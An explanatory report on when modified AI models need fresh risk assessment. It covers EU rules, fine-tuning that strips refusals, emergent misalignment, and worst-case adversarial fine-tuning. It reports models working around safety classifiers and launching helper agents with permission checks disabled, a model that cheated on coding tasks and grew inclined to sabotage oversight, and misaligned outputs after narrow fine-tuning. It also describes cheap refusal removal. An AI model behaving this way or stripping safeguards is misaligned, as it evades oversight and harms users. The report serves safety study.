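# When a modified AI model needs its own risk assessment

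## What a risk assessment covers and how models change afterwards

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. These tests cover one particular version of the weights, but the weights rarely stay the same. The developer trains the model further and releases an update, and customers adapt it to their own work. If the weights are public (an "open-weight" model), anyone can download and alter them.

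The *original model* is the one the developer assessed. A *modified version* is any model made from it by changing, compressing or combining its weights, or by training on its outputs. Someone *inherits* the assessment when they rely on the original's test results and risk judgement without repeating them. This is common and often sensible, since many changes are small and good tests are expensive. It can also go wrong without anyone noticing, because a modified version often keeps the original's name and much of its documentation.

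### The parts of an assessment

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* provides a fairly detailed template for risk assessment. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training compute exceeded 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

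Signatories first test whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or work for long periods without supervision. A low score means little if the testers did not try hard, so the chapter requires serious "elicitation". Testers give the model tools, better prompts and more computing time, or even fine-tune it, until they get as much out of it as a capable misuser could.

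A model's propensities need different tests from its capabilities. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes what a model can do "when pushed to the limit" from the tendencies it shows by default. A model may be able to deceive its user but almost never do so, and a model with modest abilities may still invent facts often.

The assessment then covers safeguards, measures meant to stop the model from causing harm, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. Signatories have to test these against attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass the model's refusals, and fine-tuning that removes the refusals.

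The last part of the assessment is a judgement. The company estimates how likely and severe each harm is, compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance, adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and decides whether to go ahead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has all four parts. On capabilities, the company concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On propensities, monitoring of internal use found the model working around safety classifiers or launching helper agents with permission checks disabled in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. On safeguards, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

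Turning such figures into a risk rating takes judgement. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In a test of political influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. The company classed that result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to tell strong models apart and measured effects on simulated people. Another assessor could accept every number in the card but weigh the incidents and the test result differently.

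Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also show that a test result for one configuration may not apply to another, even when the weights are identical. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, which Anthropic gives only to vetted users, has more permissive safeguards. A test of how often the product helps with a dangerous request can therefore come out differently for the two, and the card states throughout which configuration Anthropic tested. On Anthropic's own website, adding safety instructions to the system prompt (the standing text a model receives before the user's message) also improved the handling of harmful requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next release.

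A test result also applies only to the model at one point in time, with one set of weights run in one configuration. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and choose some as snapshots, which are fixed versions for testing or release. Anthropic's results come from the final snapshots unless the card specifies otherwise.

### How models change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by over 100 experts, divides a model's development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the large first training run, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, which covers all training after that, turns this "base model" into something useful. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their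 specifications. They then build the model into a product, release it, and keep improving it in response to what happens in use. They often do this by fine-tuning the model further, because repeating the pre-training would cost far too much. A model on the market is therefore normally still changing, and outsiders may be changing copies of it at the same time.

| Modification | What it does | Example |
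|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts a trained model's weights with additional data | An insurer trains a model on its old letters so that new drafts match the house style |
| Reinforcement learning | Adjusts the weights by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones | A software firm rewards a coding model whenever its code passes the tests |
| Continued pre-training | Resumes the first kind of training on a large body of new text | A developer adds a year of news to a model whose knowledge has aged |
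| Distillation | Trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" | A phone maker trains a small assistant on a large model's answers |
| Quantization | Stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model runs more cheaply | A student cuts 16-bit weights to 4 bits so that the model fits on a laptop |
| Pruning | Removes weights or whole components that contribute little | A carmaker trims a speech model to fit a dashboard chip |
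| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models into one | A hobbyist averages a model that is good at Italian with one that is good at mathematics |
| Unlearning | Changes the weights to remove particular knowledge | A developer tries to make a model forget a private person's address |

The categories overlap. Reinforcement learning is often a form of fine-tuning, and so is distillation when the student is an existing model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lighter form, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, which makes it much cheaper. Unlike the other methods, distillation can transfer a teacher model's behaviour to a student that contains none of its weights. It can also be very cheap. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with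 as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

Other changes leave the weights as they are. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission on measuring how far a modified version differs from its original, includes better prompts, access to tools and different ways of sampling (choosing among the model's possible outputs) in this group. Giving a chatbot a memory of facts about its user is another such change, since the memory only changes the text that the model receives. Changes of this kind can still affect risk. Under the Commission's chapter, new tools or more computing power at the time of use can be reason enough to update a risk assessment, as can further post-training.

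### A hospital supplier and three questions

Suppose a company that sells software to hospitals downloads an open-weight model whose developer has assessed its risks and found them acceptable. The company fine-tunes the model on several thousand anonymised discharge letters to draft new ones. It then quantizes the model from 16 bits to 4 so that it can run on a server inside the hospital and patient records never leave the building.

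Some of the developer's evidence probably still applies to the modified model. Training on discharge letters is unlikely to teach a model to attack a power grid, and quantization most likely lowers performance, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note. If the developer tested hard and found that the original could not do such things, that is still decent evidence about the modified version. The safeguard results are less reliable, because the modified version lacks any filters that the developer ran on its own servers, and the supplier has twice altered the weights that contain the trained refusals. As for propensities, the developer may have measured how often the model invents facts in answer to general questions, but a doctor can infer little from that about how often it invents a drug dose.

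The supplier can run its own tests, but their results are also limited in scope. Patient data differ between hospitals and change over time, so the supplier may repeat the same fine-tuning for each customer, and each repetition produces a different model. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, measured how much repeated runs can differ. They took 36 training setups for a model that detects made-up answers and ran each one 59 times, changing only the random seed. In one setup, most runs scored about 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5, but about one in five fell below the required score and several were close to guessing. A detector that fails this way may flag nothing, just as a working detector would if there were no made-up answers. These were narrow classifiers, many of them built on small and old models, so the one-in-five figure should not be applied to a letter-writing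 model. The lack of documentation is a more general problem. Choi and colleagues surveyed the public documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models, and none included a figure for how often the training fails.

Test scores can't determine whether the result is legally a new model. A recital (part of the explanatory preamble) of the AI Act allows that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models", but doesn't specify when that happens. The supplier is a *downstream modifier*, meaning an actor that modifies a general-purpose model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. The *provider* develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. For downstream modifiers, the main criterion in the Commission's guidance is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training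 on a few thousand letters uses far less.

The supplier may still acquire duties in another way. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes systems that move into a stricter risk tier when someone puts them to a new use. That could happen if the hospital began using the letter-writer to rank emergency patients. But those duties concern the product and its use in the hospital, so meeting them would not show whether the underlying model had become easier to misuse.

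It is also unclear who must do the testing. The original developer knows the model and owns the specialised tests, but it may never learn that the supplier exists, and it cannot recall weights it has published. The supplier made the change and holds the new weights, but it probably employs nobody who could run a bioweapons evaluation. The hospital sees only the finished product, and its patients are the ones affected by errors. Choi and colleagues find the same split with failed training runs, where whoever runs the training is best placed to count the failures, but the people who rely on the model suffer the consequences.

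Whether a modified model is legally new is a separate question from whether the old evidence still holds. In this case, the model may well not count as new under the law, and so need no new assessment, even though the refusal results are no longer reliable. Conversely, a developer could spend so much compute on a harmless extension that the result legally counts as a new model, even though nearly all the old evidence still holds.

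### The cost of testing and the cost of trust

Testing every modified version from scratch would settle the question about evidence, but few could manage it. The Commission's chapter gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, and evaluators also need expert staff and enough compute for repeated runs. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so four weeks of testing would take up 40% of the time between the two releases. A service that fine-tunes a separate model for each customer could not test every model this way.

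Letting modified models inherit the original's risk assessment without limit saves work at first, but modifications accumulate. If one person merges two models, another fine-tunes the result, and a third quantizes it, the final model may carry the safety claims of an original that it hardly resembles. Unlimited inheritance would also let a careless or dishonest developer avoid a proper assessment by having a milder version assessed and then training it further.

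Developers reuse part of the old evidence. Signatories of the EU code need not duplicate earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Developers can also rely partly on comparison with another model, even where neither is a modified version of the other. In July 2026, Anthropic judged the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 to be very low, partly because it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. Within two months, Anthropic had become less certain about alignment risk and rated Mythos 5.1 "low" rather than "very low". A judgement based on an earlier model's rating can therefore go out of date without any change to the weights if the reasons for that rating change.

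Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that there is no objective point at which a changed model becomes a different one. They compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owner has replaced every plank. Regulators and developers still have to draw a line, and where it should go depends on what they want it for. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) sets out several candidates with their drawbacks. The amount of fine-tuning is relatively easy to measure but is a poor guide to risk on its own. A rule about the type of data, such as material on chemical or biological weapons, targets the dangerous cases but misses every modification that is not fine-tuning. A rule based on how much more capable the model has become is likely to track some risks well, but applying it requires evaluating the modified model, which can happen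 only after the model has been made.

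## How fine-tuning and further training change capabilities and safeguards

The amount of fine-tuning is a poor guide to risk because some properties of a model change much more easily than others. A few minutes of training can remove most of a model's refusals, while a long and expensive run may add little to its skill at hacking. The model's general tendencies can also shift in ways that the person training it didn't want or expect.

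### How a small update can change a model widely

Supervised fine-tuning starts from example conversations, each with a request and the answer that the model should give. The training looks for a change to the weights that makes those answers more probable. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal like this:

minimise over Δθ: −Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ)

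Here θ is the original model's weights and Δθ is the change to them. For each example, s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and a is the desired answer. The sum runs over all the examples and includes no other inputs. So if the easiest way to make the example answers more likely also makes the model more likely to help with dangerous requests, the training does not penalize that side effect.

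LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning, restricts the change to the product of two thin matrices, B and A, together called an adapter. The modified version computes with W + BA instead of the original weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 32, meaning that B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, contains about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that training less than 1% of a model's parameters typically brings large gains on the task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), one narrow fine-tune with rank-32 adapters took 20 to 75 minutes on a single data-centre GPU. But BA has the same dimensions as W and can change every entry in it, so a small adapter file doesn't guarantee a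 small change in behaviour.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it needs no example answers. A grader scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A score carries much less information than a written answer, but it can reward success at a long task for which nobody has written out the steps.

Either kind of training can affect many of a model's behaviours, because the model doesn't store them separately. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu et al., 2026) summarises research that traces refusals to a few directions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Training on an unrelated task can disturb those directions. Other researchers dispute this account because they found that the weight changes behind safety don't separate cleanly from those behind capability.

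The effect of a weight update on a model's safeguards depends on the update's direction as well as its size. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes a harmless fine-tune that raised a model's rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points. Random weight changes that matched the fine-tune's size in each part of the model produced no detectable rise. Two modified versions can therefore be equally far from the original in their weights but behave quite differently. Applying only a quarter of the fine-tuning update still raised the unsafe rate by 4 points, with no detectable fall in the task score, so a check of task performance alone would have missed the problem.

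### Why refusals are easier to remove than abilities are to add

Developers use thousands or millions of data points to train a model to be safe. Qi and colleagues removed most of the effect with 100 or fewer, which they called an "unsettling asymmetry". They suggest that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes. On this view, the model could already write the dangerous answer and safety training mainly taught it when to decline, so undoing the training means changing when it declines. By contrast, a model needs knowledge and many separate skills to break into an unfamiliar computer network, and the trainer needs data or tasks from which the model can learn them.

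OpenAI researchers found that further training could remove a model's safeguards but did little to improve its hacking ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the company's open-weight model gpt-oss further reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it could keep its scores on general benchmarks. When they instead trained it to solve hacking challenges, its hacking scores barely rose, even with a strong training system and plenty of compute.

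The asymmetry is weaker when a model already has a partial or hidden form of an ability. Developers of biology models, which process genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, have tried leaving hazardous data out of pre-training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning may still recover the harmful capabilities. Even without fine-tuning, a simple statistical readout of the internal activations of one such model, Evo 2, could predict virulence about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, so a low score on the usual test would have been misleading.

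Permanently removing an ability is also hard, because unlearning may only suppress it. Seth and colleagues cite work in which light fine-tuning restored hazardous behaviour that had been unlearned. An assessor should therefore treat a developer's claim to have removed knowledge more like evidence that the model refuses than evidence that it lacks the ability. The finding most likely to still hold after fine-tuning is that the original model failed at a task even after testers had tried hard to make it succeed, including by fine-tuning it.

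### Loss of safeguards

Qi and colleagues tested two models that were prominent in 2023. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo private but let customers fine-tune it through an online service. Llama-2-7b-Chat was a small open-weight model from Meta. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got the worst score.

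| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening of customers' training data did not stop it. The last two rows matter more for an honest developer because neither dataset is meant to make a model harmful. Mixing safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. The losses also varied by topic, with requests about malware or fraud, for example, succeeding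 more often than most others. A developer who checks only the average refusal rate can therefore miss a large loss in one area.

Both models are now obsolete, but deliberately removing refusals still works, as it did with gpt-oss. Newer evidence on whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safeguards is more mixed.

Seth and colleagues found that 15 of 16 models refused less after harmless fine-tuning. One, a clinical assistant, went from refusing 87.0% of harmful requests to refusing 57.5%, while its medical test scores stayed about the same. The researchers' employer, Lexsi Labs, publishes a software library for repairing such losses, so it has some interest in finding them. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) got less consistent results in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, which compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts.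 Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Some medical versions were safer and others less safe, with no significant benefit overall, so a hospital can't take a model's "medical" label as evidence of safety.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council found that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes made a model safer. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests after each pass through the data. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start, one of the smaller models was safer, and only the smallest was more harmful on average.

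Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models in the Canadian study began to answer everything with a single letter. The automated judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information. Measuring refusals is also different from measuring harmfulness, because a model can accept a bad request and then write something harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same institution, found surprising variation in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup.

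So harmful training data reliably removes refusals, while the effect of harmless data is hard to predict in size and sometimes even in direction. In both cases, the original model's refusal rate is a poor guide to the modified version's. The company in the earlier example, which fine-tunes a model on discharge letters, should therefore repeat the refusal tests on its own version. Seth and colleagues argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is typically best placed to do this, because the refusals were lost only in their version. Testing a few hundred prompts costs far less than a full bioweapons evaluation, but somebody should read a sample of the answers as well as the judge's scores.

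### Unintended changes in behaviour

Refusal tests measure how a model responds when someone asks for help with something harmful. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a model harmful when nobody asks for it. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication. Betley and colleagues called the effect "emergent misalignment".

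One control model was trained on secure code and did not become misaligned, which suggested that programming data alone was not the cause. A second was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. It also appeared normal, so insecure code by itself didn't seem to be enough, and the apparent intent behind it seemed to matter. The best-known figures probably overstate how common the misalignment was. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that the rate was 20% on eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

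At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per field. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. After training on wrong answers about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Rewarding bad advice in reinforcement learning had similar effects on o3-mini, a reasoning model. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the modified model had become slightly incoherent.

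It is still unclear which models are susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so in one run but not in the other. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour as

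Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. A rise in deception from 60% to 77%, for example, would score about 0.43. The average ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw a consistent effect. Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on insecure code, while most of Domingues and colleagues' 13 datasets contained other material, such as incorrect financial advice, and smaller models may react more strongly to that. Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture may also explain its near-perfect score, since the adapters left much of the model untouched. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly seven points of general capability, which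 may explain part of its poor score. Domingues and colleagues also ran each combination only once, which is a real weakness because repeated runs can produce very different results.

Good behavior in the original model gives little protection against misalignment from later fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pre-training data differed in how it portrayed AI. Some initially behaved much better than others, but all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on each of three datasets.

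Researchers also disagree about the cause, which matters because the cause affects how to test for the problem. Wang and colleagues attribute it to "personas", characters that a model learns to imitate from its pre-training text. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, they found a feature they labelled a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers traced the features to web texts about villains and domination.

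In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think that the persona account includes too little about the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the centre of the harmful dataset in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after training, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing the format of the same content, such as from advice to code, cut the effect by about half. They also found no single internal direction that worked for every misaligned model. When they took the direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model got worse.

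If Wang and colleagues are right, an assessor might check any modified version for a few internal features, whereas the assessor needs to know what the training data looked like to choose suitable prompts if Li and colleagues are right. Both may be partly right, since a feature could be real and still respond more strongly to some prompts than to others.

Another reason to choose prompts that resemble the training data is that they can reveal misalignment that a repair has hidden rather than removed. On standard questions, Wang and colleagues removed misalignment with 200 harmless examples, and Schreiber and Goldstein avoided it in five of seven cases by stopping the training early, when the model had learned at least 90% of the task. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found misalignment that the standard questions missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a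 mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for the answers in the form of Python code. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code also left models that looked fine on the standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from programming. Even the "educational" control, which had seemed safe in the original study, produced significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the prompts resembled its training data.

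*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution about apparent repairs. It found that misaligned models' apparent rapid recovery after a few good examples was largely a side effect of differences in answer length. When the lengths were evened out, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied, and that some of it may reflect quirks of the datasets and tests.

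For the company with the discharge letters, the risk of broad misalignment is probably low if the letters are accurate. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on harmless versions of the same data hardly changed. Letters with many wrong doses would be more worrying, given how training on bad health advice affected GPT-4o. In either case, the company should also test its model on tasks that look like discharge letters.

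### Cheap gains in capability

Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable for very little money. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the methods known at the time. Since a gain of five points means different things on different tests, the paper converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score after an improvement, and would have needed compute C′ to reach the same score without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

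Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the fine-tuning improved results on those tests by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used to train the original model.

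| What the fine-tuning taught | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost as a share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about time | About 0.1% |
| Browsing the web (WebGPT) | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% |
| Imitating a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
| Science and mathematics, from carefully cleaned data | About 5 on science tests, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% |
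| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | About 0.3% |

All of these fall far below the one-third of original training compute that the European Commission uses as its main criterion for downstream modifiers. Some other methods, such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt, needed no training.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had limited confidence in each estimate. Most gains were also confined to a narrow range of tasks. The gain of 3,900 at following instructions is so large mostly because the original model hadn't been trained to follow them and did so badly, and it doesn't mean that the model became 3,900 times better at other tasks, such as chemistry.

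That also helps to reconcile these large gains with the asymmetry described earlier. Fine-tuning improves a model most where the developer has left easy improvements unmade. Models from 2020 to 2023 had little or no training in using tools or working through long problems. Newer models often get a great deal of both before release, much of it through reinforcement learning. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change in general ability from further training of gpt-oss, and looked for improvements in specific areas instead.

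Their results fit that expectation fairly well. Reinforcement learning with a web browser and specialist data substantially improved the model's scores on many biology tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks and browsing seldom helped, so there was little room for improvement. These results come from one 2025 model, trained by its own developer. A model with less thorough post-training, or a field its developer had not prepared it for, could show much larger gains.

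### Testing the worst plausible fine-tune

If anyone can alter a model after release, the developer can try to anticipate the changes by making the most dangerous version it can and testing that. This approach especially suits open-weight models, since the developer cannot recall them. The developer assumes that the trained refusals won't survive, so it doesn't need to establish whether they will.

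OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a compute budget of several million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Starting from a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, they removed the refusals from one version, trained a second further in biology, and trained a third further in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept all three private.

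The team compared the results with two kinds of baseline. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking showed what an attacker could already download. The closed model o3 was a reference point because OpenAI, its developer, had already rated it below the "High" capability level in its own risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, the team used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, so that the comparison measured ability.

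In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was about equal to o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It did well on written questions but remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, training on 264 hacking puzzles slightly improved its score on professional-level puzzles, but the difference could have been chance. In simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many steps together, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

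OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either field, even with robust fine-tuning. OpenAI released the weights. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them.

A test like this is useful to people who modify the model later. If a well-equipped team tried hard to make gpt-oss dangerous in biology and failed, a company that fine-tunes it on discharge letters is very unlikely to do so by accident. The company can rely on that part of the assessment with some confidence, but the test didn't cover refusals or emergent misalignment, so it provides no reassurance about either.

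The result is also an imperfect upper bound. The training data were fairly small and left out important skills. For instance, they included many cryptography examples but none of real, previously unknown software flaws. The team used simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by letting a model delegate parts of a task to helper agents. They also didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data, and acknowledged that this might have produced further gains. However, they found some evidence that such gains would not come easily, because OpenAI's o4-mini, whose training data had not undergone the same reduction in biology content, did no better on the biology tests once its refusals were removed.

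Methods will also improve while the weights stay public. Many of the modified gpt-oss's failures in cybersecurity came from general weaknesses. It managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Better software around the model might fix some of this without changing the weights. The August 2025 finding is therefore best read as "not dangerous with the methods that OpenAI had then", and it becomes less informative as methods improve.

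The other open-weight models received no such fine-tuning, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, which made the test stricter. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing new models with existing ones. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass even as capabilities build up to a dangerous level. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on capability.

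In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, proposed making such tests standard. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. Published tests of this kind still appear to be rare for the open-weight models of 2026. Without such a test, a person who modifies a model has only the developer's results for the unmodified version, which reveal little about what further training could bring out.

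Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take so much hardware and expertise to run and fine-tune that mainly well-resourced attackers can exploit them, which makes the problem somewhat smaller. But one such attacker is enough to produce a dangerous version, which others can then copy.

Davidson and colleagues proposed applying protective measures below the capability level considered dangerous, as a "safety buffer" to allow for better methods. Tse and colleagues likewise want more cautious capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. The size of the margin should depend on how much more capability later methods can draw out of a model. The 2023 survey suggests they can add a lot, at least on particular tasks, while the cybersecurity results for gpt-oss suggest they add rather little once a developer has trained a model thoroughly. A developer who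 isn't sure which case applies should probably leave the larger margin, because tightening the limit later won't affect copies people already have.

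## How distillation, quantization and merging change a model

Fine-tuning starts from weights that somebody may already have tested. A distilled student model has its own weights, often none of them taken from the teacher, so the teacher's test results are only indirect evidence about the student. Quantization rounds the model's existing weights. Merging combines two or more models, whose risk assessments may differ.

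### How much ability passes to a student

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. If the developer can also see the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from those directly. Suppose the teacher, completing "The capital of Australia is", gives 90% to "Canberra" and 8% to "Sydney". The written answer contains only "Canberra", while the probabilities also show which wrong answer came closest. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, combine both signals in one quantity that training tries to make small:

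loss = (1 − α) × (error on the example answers) + α × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

The number α, set to 0.5, determines how much the teacher influences training. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text, and training moves the student's probabilities at each word towards the teacher's.

A student model can come close to the performance of a much larger teacher. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 together with six students. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned open models from the Qwen and Llama families on 800,000 samples generated with R1. The table shows the percentage of problems that R1 and four of the students solved at the first attempt.

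| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

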